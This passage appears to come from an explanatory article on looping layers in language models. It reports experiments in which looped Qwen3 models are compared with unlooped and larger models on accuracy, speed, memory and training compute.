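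The training-free loop in Qwen3-8B doesn't clearly pass the first test, because its small gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 were not statistically significant. The unlooped Qwen3-14B scored significantly higher than the looped model on MATH-500 (80.2 percent against 76.6), but their GSM8K scores did not differ significantly. Compute wasn't quite equal in this comparison, because Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long. However, another loop, which was more accurate on its own text-based score, made Qwen3-8B slower than Qwen3-14B and still left it behind on MATH-500.

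Light training didn't improve the frozen model's loop either. Before training, a similar loop in Qwen3-8B raised the GSM8K score from 88.7 to 92.0 percent. After 33 million tokens of training, the looped model scored within one point of its unlooped twin on every test, because training had given the twin most of the same improvement.

Even for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, switching to a larger model is often better than looping. On an H100 generating one text at a time, the looped model takes 25.3 milliseconds per token and the unlooped 4-billion-parameter model takes 29.2, or 15 percent longer. After the same short fine-tune, the looped model scores 48 percent and the larger one 83 percent. But the larger model needs 8.1 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.5, and it generates about half as many tokens per second when the graphics card handles many texts at once. A loop therefore makes most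 sense on a device that can't hold a larger model.

### Whether more training would change the result

These fine-tunes trained the loops on at most half a billion tokens, about a hundredth of what retrofitted recurrence used. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore also continued pretraining the 0.8- and 4-billion-parameter models for up to 5.2 billion tokens. The second pass began to lower the model's own loss within 50 million tokens, but the looped models needed about 500 million to overtake their twins.

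The crossover also occurred in the 4-billion-parameter model, so that model may have failed in the fine-tuning tests partly because it had too little training. Too little training can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model gained from its loop after only 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. A lower loss on ordinary text also doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

After 5 billion tokens, the looped version of the smaller model was ahead of its unlooped twin, which needed 1.18 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. But looped training runs 1.25 times as many layers per token, so training the twin for longer would have been a better use of the same compute. This continued pretraining also left every model worse at reasoning than a plain fine-tune of the original.

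Looped models converted with longer training have done better against the same models trained identically without a loop. Sukthanker and Cameron cite Closing the Loop, a 2026 project that converted Qwen3-1.7B with 60 to 84 billion tokens. The looped model beat its unlooped counterpart but still trailed a larger base model. The model size at which loops stop helping may therefore depend on how long the model trains with them.

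Looped models trained from scratch have given mixed results. Sukthanker and Cameron's 113-million-parameter looped model reached a loss of 3.289, slightly better than its twin's 3.308, but an unlooped model with the same training compute reached 3.250. That experiment used only 13 tokens per parameter. Ekbote and colleagues found their savings at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, where more text improves a model less and a second pass is therefore more likely to be the better use of compute. Sukthanker and Cameron also report that, at larger scales, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) found that looped mixture-of-experts models beat standard ones with the same pretraining compute.
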